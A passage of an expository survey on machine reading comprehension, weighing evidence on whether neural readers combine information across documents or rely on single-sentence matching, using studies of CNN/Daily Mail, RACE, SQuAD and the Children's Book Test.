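# Do neural reading systems understand whole documents or match single sentences?

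## The reading task and the two explanations

Machine reading comprehension is a field of artificial intelligence research in which a computer program receives a text and a question about it and must return the answer the text supports. Schools test children's reading in much the same way. Since 2015 most of the programs have been neural networks, which learn the task from very many worked examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They got good scores fairly quickly, but a score does not show how a network arrived at its answers. One explanation is that the network combines information from across the text into some account of the whole and answers from that. The other is that it finds a single sentence resembling the question and picks a name out of it.

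The dispute took its present form when Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) concluded in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that the neural networks of the time mostly worked from single sentences. Researchers have since asked whether the same is true of later networks, including large language models.

### Passages, questions and scores

A reading comprehension task consists of a passage, a question and an answer. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as estimating p(a | c, q), the probability that a is the right answer given the document c and the question q. The program returns the answer with the highest probability.

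The form of the test determines which answers are possible. In a cloze question, the test's makers remove a word or name from a sentence and the program has to restore it. In span extraction, the program marks a stretch of words in the passage. A typical network for this gives every word one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. It then scores a stretch by multiplying the first word's start probability by the last word's end probability. Multiple-choice tests supply the options, which need not appear in the passage. *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, by Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa, gives an example from MCTest, a 2013 collection of children's stories with four questions each. James the Turtle eats two jars of pudding in a grocery store and then walks to a fast food restaurant. The program has to answer where he went after the grocery store,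 choosing from his freezer, a fast food restaurant, his room and his desk.

The usual score for cloze and multiple-choice tests is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Extracted answers are harder to score because a program can find the right place but include an extra word, so researchers report two numbers. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over all questions, where precision P is the share of the program's words that are in the reference answer and recall R is the share of the reference answer's words that the program found. If the reference answer is "businessman" and the program extracts "American businessman", the exact-match score is 0, but precision is one half and recall is one, so F1 is about 0.67.

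These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. A CNN article in the data that Hermann and colleagues built mentions about 26 people, places and organisations, so guessing randomly among them would be right about one time in 26. Always choosing the article's most frequent name that isn't already in the question was right on 39.3% of the CNN test questions. That rule is a shortcut, meaning that it produces right answers without the skill the question was supposed to test.

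### A million questions from news summaries

Until 2015, people had to write the questions by hand, and the resulting collections covered only hundreds of documents, far too few to train a neural network. Hermann and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, noticed that they could make questions from news websites. CNN and the *Daily Mail* both printed a few bullet points with their articles to summarise the main facts, and these usually reworded the article instead of copying sentences from it. Blanking out a name in a bullet point turns it into a cloze question about the article, and blanking out a different name makes another question.

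The team collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*. They dropped articles longer than 2,000 words and questions whose answer did not appear in the article. This left about 380,000 training questions from CNN and 879,000 from the *Daily Mail*, on articles that averaged nearly 800 words.

Some questions could be answered without reading the article. One *Daily Mail* headline, turned into a question, asked about a hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X. Anyone who has seen a few issues of the newspaper can fill in "cancer", and so can a program that has only counted which words tend to follow which. To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless markers. They ran a coreference program, which groups the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, on each article and its question, and gave each group one marker, such as ent212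 (Chen and colleagues print them in the style @entity4). The software reshuffled the markers each time it loaded an item, so a network could not learn anything lasting about ent212.

One of their examples concerns the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. After anonymisation, the question read "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer was ent193, which stood for Oisin Tymon. Someone who followed the news in 2015 could answer the original question from memory, but everyone has to consult the article to answer the anonymised version. For this reason, the team wrote that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

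That is a stronger claim than the procedure supports. Removing the names makes the article necessary, but it doesn't establish how much of the article a program has to use. Hermann and colleagues stated, without giving a count, that most of the questions required several sentences. One of their own baselines, which ignored grammar and meaning, suggests otherwise. It aligned each candidate name in the article with the blank in the question, then added up the distance from each question word to its nearest match in the article, counting at most eight per word. It chose the name with the smallest total. This method scored 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the *Daily Mail*, well above a system that used a grammatical parser to work out who did what to whom (40.2% and 35.5%). The team's best neural networks reached 63.8% and 69.0%. The word-distance result surprised the team, who attributed it to the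 many words that the bullet points shared with the articles and expected the method to do much worse on ordinary questions.

The markers also had side effects. Chen and colleagues pointed out that finding the names and grouping the mentions is part of reading, and in this data it is already done for the program. Errors in the grouping can also lower the program's score. In one case from Hermann and colleagues, the coreference software failed to connect "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge" and gave the two names different markers. The network chose one marker and the answer key had the other, so a correct identification counted as a mistake.

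### Matching, paraphrase and discourse

A short invented passage makes the competing explanations easier to tell apart.

> Marta Ruiz opened a bakery in Leeds in 2009. Her brother Paul kept the books. Two years later the oven failed, and she sold the shop to a former employee, Dana Cole.

Local matching means choosing an answer by how similar the question is to the words near a candidate. For the question "Who opened a bakery in Leeds?", the word-distance method would choose "Marta Ruiz" because "opened", "bakery" and "Leeds" all appear within five words of her name, and it could do this without any knowledge of what a bakery is.

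A program can't answer the question "Who looked after the firm's accounts?" by counting shared words, because the passage contains neither "looked after" nor "accounts". It has to recognize that "kept the books" means the same thing. Paraphrase recognition, the ability to tell that two differently worded sentences have the same meaning, is a real linguistic skill. But the program still needs only the passage's second sentence to answer the question.

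To answer the question "In which city is the shop that Dana Cole bought?", a reader has to take "the shop" in the last sentence to be the bakery in the first, because no sentence mentions both Cole and a city. Discourse-level understanding means combining information across sentences in this way, through reference, time, cause and argument, into one account of what the text says.

Relation extraction, the term in Chen and colleagues' verdict, comes from older work on filling databases with facts from text. It means finding which entity stands in a given relation to another. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) defines the version relevant here. Given a relation R, an entity e and a sentence s, the program must return every stretch of words a in s for which R(e, a) holds, or nothing if there is none. For example, given the relation "occupation",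 the entity Steve Jobs and a sentence describing him as an American businessman, inventor and industrial designer, it should return "businessman", "inventor" and "industrial designer".

Levy and colleagues observed that this is equivalent to answering the question "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" from that sentence. So relation extraction is already a kind of reading comprehension, and calling a network a relation extractor does not mean that it understands nothing, since it may be excellent at paraphrase. The charge is about evidence scope, which is how much of a text a reader needs to answer a question, whether one sentence, a passage or the whole text.

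Small changes of wording can move a question from one level to another. Sugawara and colleagues show this with two sentences about a boy, John, who is annoyed because his sister Sylvia has eaten his cake. Asking why he was annoyed requires only the causal link, which the text states with "because". If the question uses "irritated" instead, the program must also recognise a synonym. If the expected answer is that *Sylvia* ate the cake, the program must connect "his sister" to a name given in the other sentence. The event is the same in each case, so it is hard to tell what a question requires from its topic or from how clever it sounds.

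### How much human readers infer

Psychologists have studied reading for decades and found that people do it less well than one might expect, so human reading may be a poor definition of discourse-level understanding.

The most influential account is Walter Kintsch's. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978), which he wrote with Teun van Dijk, describes a text's meaning at a local and a global level. *Comprehension*, by Kintsch and Rawson, explains the later version. A reader turns the words into propositions, which are small units of meaning, and links them when they concern the same thing or one follows from another. This network is the microstructure. The larger topics and their order form the macrostructure, and the two together make up the textbase, which represents what the text expresses.

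A reader who forms only a textbase can repeat a passage but can infer little from it. In Kintsch and Rawson's example of a school text about heart valves, a reader with a correct textbase could report that the sentences were about valves but could not work out how the heart functions. The reader would need a situation model for that, which is a mental model of the situation the text describes and draws on prior knowledge as well as the words. A situation model of the bakery passage would include the likelihood that Ruiz sold because of the broken oven, although the passage gives no reason for the sale.

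Kintsch (1988), in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension*, proposed the construction-integration model as a mechanism for this. In the construction phase, the reader makes many inferences in parallel, with little regard for relevance. Integration then quickly deactivates the ones that do not fit (Kintsch, 2005). For example, "kept the books" might briefly bring to mind novels as well as ledgers, and the surrounding business talk would then leave only the ledgers. Working memory limits the whole process. According to Kintsch and Rawson, it holds only about four chunks, and reading will not newly connect two ideas unless both are in working memory at the same time.

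In 1992 Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis, which states that readers, unless asked to do more, make only those inferences that rest on quickly available information or that they need to connect neighbouring statements. Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso replied with a constructionist theory in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994). They held that readers search for meaning, trying to build a representation that is coherent both locally and globally and that explains why the text mentions the things it does. They also held that readers construct only some of the possible inferences under most conditions. In a companion article, *Minimal or Global Inference During Reading* (1994), Singer and colleagues listed what they saw as serious shortcomings of minimalism. The commentary *Minimalism versus constructionism* called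 the choice a false dichotomy, since connecting two neighbouring sentences often takes the kind of constructive work that minimalists had set aside.

McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, describes experiments that tested whether readers connect a pronoun with the character it refers to. In one story, Mary and John do the dishes, Mary scratches John with a knife, "and then she dropped it on the counter". The word "she" can only mean Mary. The texts appeared at 250 milliseconds per word, close to a student's normal reading speed, and participants then had to confirm quickly whether a given name had occurred. If they had connected "she" with Mary, they should have responded faster to "Mary" relative to "John" after the pronoun, but four experiments with 157 people found no reliable gain. When McKoon slowed the texts down, cut them to one sentence and asked who had performed the action, the right character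 did have an advantage.

The fast result is the absence of an effect, in stories that kept both characters equally prominent, so it doesn't show that people generally skip pronouns. In other experiments in the same report, readers did connect "they" with the deer in a story about hunting, and at the fast speed they connected "the criminal" with a burglar from an earlier sentence. The pattern suggests that people do the extra work when the text makes it easy or the task rewards it. Kintsch and Rawson's review similarly concludes that readers make few inferences under some conditions and far more under others. When a text mentions dark clouds and then a downpour, readers infer that the clouds caused it, but they don't necessarily predict rain from the clouds alone. Surface cues can even affect what readers think a text is about. In a study by Surber described in the review, people were more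 likely to list something as a main topic if the text kept repeating the same word for it, whether or not it was important.

A network that answers from one sentence, when one sentence is enough, may therefore be doing roughly what a hurried person does.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on this subject often treat three different claims as the same: that answering the question requires only one sentence, that the model used only one sentence, and that the model could not have used more.

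Whether a question needs only one sentence depends on the question and the passage, so people can try to settle it by reading them, but they can disagree. MCTest labels every question as requiring one sentence or several. One question labelled "one" asks for the name of Shelly's second grade teacher. Sugawara and colleagues annotated the same question and had to link "Shelly" to "she" to "her" across three sentences to reach the answer, Mrs. Borden. Both judgements are defensible, since people can differ on whether working out a pronoun counts as using another sentence. In the CNN and *Daily Mail* data, coreference software has already resolved some references, so a sentence with markers in it can carry information from elsewhere in the article.

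A correct answer does not show which parts of a passage a model used. Leeds is the only city in the bakery passage, so a program that answers every "which city" question with the only city available will get the question about Dana Cole right without combining sentences, even though the question was written to require two. If "Cole grew up in York" were added at the end, a program that picks the city nearest to Cole's name would answer York. Conversely, a network may use half the article to answer a question that needs only one sentence, and its score would be the same.

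The claim that a model could not have used more than one sentence is the strongest and the hardest to support. It implies that the model did not use more on any particular question, but a model that did not use more may still be able to. McKoon's participants did not single out Mary at normal speed, but slower reading with a different question showed that people could. To show that a network cannot use more, researchers would have to give it questions that cannot be answered from one sentence. They would probably have to train it on such questions too, since a network is unlikely to learn a skill that its training never rewards. Chen and colleagues described their systems as closer to single-sentence relation extractors than to systems that understand larger texts, but were careful to add that this was "partly because of the nature of the questions".

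## Sorting questions and errors by hand

Chen and colleagues built two systems to test how well fairly simple methods could answer the CNN and *Daily Mail* questions. They also read 100 of the CNN questions to judge what each one required, then checked which of the 100 each system got right.

Chen, Bolton and Manning suspected that the task was easier than it looked, because Hermann and colleagues had compared their networks with weak alternatives, including a grammatical baseline that relied on a parser with poor coverage.

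### A classifier and a network

The first system is a conventional classifier. For every marker e in the passage, it fills in a list of numbers f(e) that describe how e relates to the passage and the question. Training looks for weights θ that put the right answer a ahead of every other candidate:

θᵀf(a) > θᵀf(e), for every other marker e in the passage

In practice, Chen and colleagues used a ranking program that combines many small decision trees. It has the same aim as a weighted sum but is more flexible. Its input numbers come from eight kinds of feature. To see how much each kind contributed, they left out one kind at a time and measured accuracy on CNN's development questions, which are separate from the training and test questions.

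| Feature left out | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.1 |
| Whether the candidate occurs in the passage | 67.1 |
| Whether it occurs in the question | 67.0 |
| How often it occurs in the passage | 63.7 |
| Where it first occurs | 65.9 |
| Whether the one or two words beside it match those beside the blank | 60.5 |
| Its average distance from the question's words | 65.4 |
| Whether it shares a sentence with a name or verb from the question | 66.0 |
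| Whether it has the same grammatical link to a word as the blank has | 65.6 |

Leaving out the comparison of neighbouring words, which covers at most two words on either side, caused the largest loss, 6.6 points. Leaving out the candidate's frequency lowered the score by 3.4 points. The first feature could not have mattered, since every candidate occurs in the passage by definition. The small losses in the last three rows are harder to interpret, because these features all measure closeness to the question's words and can partly replace one another.

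None of the eight features lets the classifier follow a chain of facts from one sentence to the next. The classifier still scored 67.9% on the CNN test questions, higher than any network Hermann and colleagues had tried.

The second system is a neural network, a simplified version of one of theirs. A recurrent network goes through the article word by word, updating a vector (a list of numbers) as it goes, and another does the same from the last word back to the first. Joining their two vectors at word i gives the hidden state pᵢ, which represents that word in its context. A second pair of recurrent networks turns the question into a single vector q. The system then gives each word an attention weight, which is larger the better its hidden state fits the question:

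αᵢ = exp(qᵀWpᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵀWpⱼ)

W is a matrix that the system learns in training. The system then averages the hidden states pᵢ with the weights αᵢ to get o = Σᵢ αᵢpᵢ, and picks the marker in the article whose learned vector has the largest dot product with o.

This design lets the network use more than one sentence. The recurrent networks process the whole article, so a hidden state can in principle carry information from far away, and the attention weights can cover several sentences at once. If the trained network does work from single sentences, it does so because of what it learned.

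The network scored 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the *Daily Mail*, against 63.0% and 69.0% for the version it simplified. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the gain to the formula for the attention weights. Renumbering the markers in order of first appearance added another 0.9 and 0.6 points. Averaging the predictions of five such networks raised the scores to 77.6% and 79.2%.

### What 100 questions required

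Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN development set. They went through six classes in order and put each question in the first one that fit. In the examples below, letters stand for the numbered markers and X for the blank.

*Exact match* means that the words around the blank in the question also appear around a marker in the article. For example, one question reports an expert's view that it is clear A is leaning toward X, where X is the blank. The article has the same words, with B in place of X.

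In the *paraphrasing* category, exactly one sentence of the article rewords the question. For example, in one question X says he understands why A won't play at his tournament. In the article, C says that A called him personally to say he wouldn't be playing there.

A *partial clue* is an overlap that points to the answer even though no sentence fully matches the question. For example, one question mentions a television film based on A's book X. The sentence with the clue reports only A's remark that his B is not a religious book, and doesn't mention a film.

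The fourth class contains questions that need *multiple sentences*. In the printed example, A says X is doing a his-and-her duet all by himself. The article has nearly the same words, but the subject is "he", and the name appears in the previous sentence.

The last two classes cover questions that Chen and colleagues thought a person could not answer, or could not answer with confidence. In *coreference errors*, the software grouped the names wrongly. In one example, a rapper cancels a show for an organisation that has one marker in the question and a different one in the article. *Ambiguous or hard* questions include one about the reasons given for "the X plane crash". The article lists three people on board and several places, and with the names hidden it is hard to tell which one the crash is named after.

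| Class | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrasing | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference errors | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

The network answered eight more questions correctly than the classifier. It got seven more right in paraphrasing and three more in partial clues, but one fewer in each of the two unanswerable classes. Chen and colleagues concluded that neural networks are better at recognizing paraphrases.

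### What follows from the count

Each of the 73 questions in the first three classes can be answered from a single sentence. The network answered 69 of them correctly and the classifier 59. Chen and colleagues judged the network's result close to the best possible and thought more sophisticated language understanding could help little on this data.

Only two of the 100 questions needed information from several sentences, whereas Hermann and colleagues had stated that most did. The sample is small, but it is still strong evidence against their claim, because the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2% to 7%, far below a majority.

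A more serious doubt is that Chen and colleagues sorted the questions themselves and reported no measure of agreement between readers, though they did publish the list of questions with their labels. The tournament example left room for judgement. Being told that someone won't play is not quite the same as understanding why, so a stricter reader might have called it a partial clue. That would move the question from one single-sentence class to another without changing the main result. The duet example matters more, because a reader who doesn't count looking up a pronoun as using a second sentence would have put it under exact match, leaving only one multi-sentence question in the sample.

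The evidence about the network is weaker, because a network that used the whole article could have answered the same 69 questions correctly. Finding out how much of the article the network used requires other methods, such as removing sentences or examining the hidden states.

Two questions are also too few to show whether the network could join sentences. It got one of them right, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. But the rarity of such questions suggests why it might not have learned to. If 2% of the training questions also needed several sentences, that would be about 7,600 of CNN's 380,000, and a network that never learned to join sentences would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy.

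*Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) includes an example of an error by its network. The network, built at the same time as Chen's, adds up the attention on all mentions of each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. It scored 69.5% on CNN. In the example, the right marker occurred three times in the article, once with the word "film". The network chose a marker that occurred seven times, six of them with "film", and Kadlec and colleagues thought the word had probably misled it. That would be local matching, helped by frequency, but this is one hand-picked case, and they did not count how often it happened.

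### Five words at a time

A network that sees only a few words at a time gives a more direct measure of how well local context can answer the questions. Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) built one in *The Goldilocks Principle*. For every mention of a candidate answer, it stores only a five-word window centered on the candidate. It adds up learned vectors for the five words, using a different set of vectors for each position, and does the same for the five words around the blank in the question, ignoring the rest of the question. The dot product of the two sums measures how well the window fits the blank, and a candidate's score is the total over all its windows.

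This network scored 60.6% on CNN. Hill and colleagues then assumed that the window it already scored highest around the right answer was the one it should find, and trained it to rank that window above those around other candidates. This raised the score to 66.8%, three points above the best network from Hermann and colleagues. A group of eleven such networks, barred from choosing names already in the question, reached 69.4%. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of how much of the task a program can do by "very local context matching".

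The network does use the rest of the article in one way. It adds up the scores of all of a candidate's windows, so frequent candidates have an advantage and separate mentions can reinforce each other. When Hill and colleagues made it use only the best window, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.0%. Adding scores is still far from combining two facts, because the network scores each window independently.

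Chen's network, which can carry information across the whole article, scored about seven points higher than the windows. This gap only roughly measures the value of wider context, because Chen and colleagues also gave the network the whole question and started it from word vectors trained on other text.

Hill and colleagues also tested the windows on their own Children's Book Test, where the program reads 20 sentences from a book and restores a word missing from the 21st. When the word was a name, people got 52.0% right from the last sentence alone and 81.6% with the preceding 20. Memory networks that stored whole sentences got 31.8%, while those that stored five-word windows got 49.3%, or 66.6% with the changed training. Storing more text at a time made this kind of network worse, probably because it crudely summed the words, which made those in long sentences hard to tell apart. Hill and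 colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the hidden states of recurrent readers also focus on small windows.

### The predicted ceiling

Chen and colleagues considered 25 of the 100 CNN questions they sampled unanswerable, so they predicted that no system would score "much above 75%" on CNN, apart from lucky guesses. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval for the unanswerable share is about 17% to 35%, which puts the ceiling anywhere between 65% and 83%. Their network got four of the 25 right, so a system that guessed equally well on those and answered every other question correctly would score 79%.

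Later systems came close to that figure but did not pass it. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) introduced BiDAF, a network that matches the passage and the question in both directions. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016) described a network that reads the article several times and uses the question to filter each word's vector on every pass. *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) added links between expressions that refer to the same thing, so the network could pass information directly from one mention to the next.

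| System | CNN test (%) | *Daily Mail* test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best network from Hermann and colleagues | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Five-word windows, single network (Hill and colleagues) | 66.8 | – |
| Classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Attention Sum Reader (Kadlec and colleagues) | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Single network (Chen and colleagues) | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Five networks averaged (Chen and colleagues) | 77.6 | 79.2 |
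| Gated-Attention Reader (Dhingra and colleagues) | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Gated-Attention Reader with added links | 78.6 | – |

CNN scores rose by about ten points from 2015 to 2016 and by less than one point after that. Dhingra and colleagues found that their lead over the next best system on CNN was not statistically significant. Adding links raised their reader's score by 0.7 points and a simpler recurrent reader's by 2.5. Because these links can cross sentence boundaries, the simpler reader may have been missing a little useful information from outside the sentence.

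The flattening fits the prediction, but researchers had also begun to lose interest in the data. Soricut and Ding (2016), in *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors*, cited Chen and colleagues for a human-level accuracy of around 75% and declared the dataset "headed towards retirement". Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2018) left both news collections out of *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering* because models had reached human-level performance on them. Chen and colleagues had estimated, from their own reading of 100 CNN questions, how many had a recoverable answer. They had not measured human performance or sorted any *Daily Mail* questions.

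### Question sets with more multi-sentence questions

Other researchers sorted other collections into similar classes, so the collections can be compared. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) built *RACE* from English exams for Chinese school students aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote its nearly 98,000 multiple-choice questions to test reading.

In one passage, set when recipients paid the postage on letters, a girl named Alice looks at an envelope, hands it back to the mailman and tells him she can't afford it. A gentleman pays for her, and she then explains that her fiancé had agreed to put signs on the envelope, so she already knew his news. The exam asks why she handed the letter back. Local matching would favour the option that she had no money, because that is what she told the mailman. The right answer is that she already knew what the letter said, and a reader has to use her later explanation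 to reinterpret her earlier excuse.

Lai and colleagues had two crowd workers answer and label each of 500 questions. They compared the results with those of Chen and colleagues for the CNN dataset, and with labels by Adam Trischler and colleagues for two span-extraction datasets, SQuAD and NewsQA. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and the question writers worked from the headlines.

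| Class (% of questions) | CNN | SQuAD | NewsQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 13.0 | 39.8 | 32.7 | 15.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0 | 34.3 | 27.0 | 19.2 |
| Inference from one sentence | 19.0 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 33.4 |
| Several sentences | 2.0 | 11.9 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | 25.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

NewsQA is the most telling comparison because its articles come from the same news outlet as those used by Hermann and colleagues. About 20% of its questions required several sentences to answer, compared with 2% of the cloze questions. The articles therefore contained plenty of material for multi-sentence questions, but removing names from bullet points seldom produced them.

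Lai and colleagues trained Chen's network on RACE and estimated that 94.5% of the questions had a clear correct answer. The network scored 43.3%, while guessing gets about 25%. It did no better on word-matching questions than on those that required reasoning, so the scores by class don't support the idea that it failed because the questions needed more than one sentence. A simple program that counts shared words did do better on the word-matching questions, as expected.

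One reason Lai and colleagues suggested is that reasoning questions made up more of the training data. Another is that the options for an easy question can have nearly the same vectors, as with "green", "red" and "blue". RACE also has less than a quarter as many training questions as CNN. The drop from 73.6% on CNN to 43.3% on RACE shows that the network's success did not carry over to school exams, but it doesn't show that difficulty joining sentences was the cause.

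### Easy and hard questions in twelve collections

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, combined automatic sorting with hand labels. They examined 12 collections, including SQuAD, NewsQA, RACE and MCTest but not the CNN and *Daily Mail* questions. They used BiDAF to answer the questions in seven collections and the Gated-Attention Reader for the other five, which were multiple-choice.

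A question counted as hard if the reading system got no credit when it saw only the question's first two words, and the right answer lay outside the sentence that shared the most words with the question. All other questions were easy. One SQuAD question meets neither condition. It asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. BiDAF gave that answer even when "When" was the only word of the question it saw, and the date is also in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

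Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard, compared with 58.8% in RACE and 62.4% in MCTest. Scores on the hard questions were much lower. BiDAF's F1 on SQuAD was 77.2 overall and 45.2 on the hard questions, while the Gated-Attention Reader's accuracy on MCTest fell from 34.3% to 4.3%.

Part of this drop comes from the sorting itself. Random guessing among four options would get about 25% of the hard MCTest questions right, so difficulty alone cannot explain a score of 4.3%. The first test had removed every question that the reader could answer from two words, and the reader presumably kept giving the same wrong answers to the others once it saw the remaining words. The scores show that the easy questions raised the overall results, but they understate how well the readers handled the hard ones.

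The hand labels avoid this problem. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each of 12 collections, 720 in all, without knowing which questions were hard or how the systems had answered them. In 10 of the collections, hard questions required several sentences more often than easy ones did: 77% against 59% in RACE, 73% against 47% in MCTest, and 47% against 29% in NarrativeQA, whose questions are about summaries of books and films. In SQuAD the pattern was reversed, with 17% of hard questions and 23% of easy ones requiring several sentences. Most of the multi-sentence questions involved working out what a pronoun or other expression referred to. Causal links were much rarer, appearing in 13% of the hard RACE questions and 3% of the easy ones.

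These percentages are far higher than those of Lai and colleagues, whose crowd workers found that 26% of RACE questions needed several sentences. Weighting the two RACE samples by the sizes of the easy and hard parts gives about 69%. This is probably because Sugawara and colleagues counted a subordinate clause as a separate sentence. They also recorded whether a question needed several sentences separately from the other skills, whereas Lai and colleagues treated this as one class among five. Estimates for SQuAD vary too, from about 22% by the same weighting to 12% from Trischler and colleagues and 8% from Sewon Min and colleagues. Comparing numbers from different studies is therefore a poor way to rank collections, although both studies that labelled SQuAD, NewsQA and RACE put RACE highest.

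Sugawara and colleagues also measured how strongly each label correlated with the readers' scores. For BiDAF, the correlation between needing several sentences and the score was −0.12, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The correlation was −0.29 for needing outside knowledge and 0.27 for needing only word matching. They found no significant correlation with any of the three labels for the Gated-Attention Reader. If these networks could not join sentences, needing several sentences should have correlated more strongly with their scores. But a reader can get a multi-sentence question right through a shortcut, which would also weaken the correlation.

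*Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* reports scores by hand-labelled class for LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a short passage from a novel. LAMBADA includes only passages where people could guess the word after reading four or five sentences but not from the last sentence alone. On 100 passages that other researchers had labelled, the Gated-Attention Reader got 51 right, and 61 with the added links. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 62% where the answer depended on coreference, but it also rose in every other class, including from 33% to 50% where outside knowledge was needed. Some classes had as few as nine passages. The results show that recurrent readers can use text beyond the final sentence, though one earlier sentence may sometimes have been enough.

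Hand-labeled questions suggest that newer models have difficulty with particular kinds of reasoning. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues had crowd workers write 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources. They compared people with eight versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, networks that learn from large amounts of general text before they train on questions. On questions whose answers people agreed on, people got 93.1% right and the models averaged 78.2%.

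A question's difficulty was measured by how far the models fell behind people on it. Passage length had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.01), and the widest average gap was on children's stories. Among 980 hand-labelled questions, those involving numbers, space and time, or logic were more common in the hard group. Half the question writers had been trying to fool a model and had an incentive to write about numbers, but the same three types were also more common among the hard questions from the other half. The labels did not record how many sentences a question needed, so a hard question about time could have depended on one sentence or on the whole passage.

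## Giving the model only part of the passage

Input ablation shows what a network needs to answer questions, whereas sorting the questions by hand shows what a person would need. Researchers withhold the question, the passage, or all but a few of the passage's sentences, and compare the network's score with its score on the full input.

If the score barely changes, the withheld text was not needed for those answers, though the network may still use that text when it has it. The result also depends on whether the researchers retrain the network on fragments. A network trained on whole passages may fail on a fragment just because the input is unfamiliar, while one trained on fragments may find shortcuts that the original never used.

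### Removing the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained existing networks on copies of five tests with either the question or the passage removed. They replaced each question with a random one but kept each passage with its right answer. They replaced each passage with a random one, or, where the network had to pick its answer out of the passage, with random words that had the candidate answers scattered among them.

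The table gives accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1. QANet was one of the best SQuAD systems at the time.

| Test | Network | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Gated-Attention Reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-Attention Reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated-Attention Reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
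| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Gated-Attention Reader | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| SQuAD | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Given a random question instead of the real one, the Gated-Attention Reader still scored 38.3% on CNN. Always choosing the article's most frequent name scores 33.2%, so the network had probably learned a similar rule. But it lost about half its accuracy without the real question, and Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the cloze tests they tried.

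This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that CNN questions rarely need several sentences, because removing the whole article can't show whether a network needs one sentence or all of them.

In Who-did-What, which Takeshi Onishi and colleagues released in 2016, the task is to fill in a person's name missing from the first sentence of a news article, using a second article about the same events. The dataset leaves the names visible. The network reached 52.2% without the right question and 41.8% without the right passage, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorised facts about particular people. This supports the decision by Hermann and colleagues to hide the names in the CNN data. But part of the difference from CNN arises because Who-did-What has only 3.5 candidates per question on average, so guessing gets roughly 29% right, against about 4% on CNN.

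SQuAD looks best of all, with an F1 of 4.0 from the question alone. The score is low partly because QANet had to mark its answer somewhere in a string of random words and could not simply produce a likely one. As with CNN, the result doesn't show how many of the passage's sentences a network needs.

The fifth test was bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with stories made from templates and a vocabulary of about 150 words. A network trained with random questions got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. In task 2, where each question is supposed to require two supporting facts, it scored 86%, against 100% with the right questions. In task 3 it scored 60% with random questions and only 39% with the right ones. The right question can't really make a story harder to understand, so the network with the full input must have trained badly. When that happens, the withheld input looks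 useless even if it isn't.

### The last of twenty sentences

The same problem affects the paper's best-known claim, which is about the Children's Book Test. Hill and colleagues built this test from 108 children's books in Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The program chooses which of ten candidate words is missing from the 21st sentence of a passage. The missing word is a name, a common noun, a verb or a preposition.

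In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper is sly and will encourage the boys to misbehave. Cropper then drives her home and is charming, and the passage ends with "Esther felt relieved." In the question, she thinks that Mr. X had exaggerated matters a little, and the reader must identify X. The answer is Baxter, whose name appears once in the 20 sentences, while Cropper's appears four times. A reader has to remember who gave the warning, and the last sentence of the passage contains neither name.

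Kaushik and Lipton nevertheless wrote that, of the passage's 20 sentences, "only the last is needed for comparably accurate prediction". They based this on results from a memory network that stores whole sentences, which they ran on the complete passage and on its last sentence alone.

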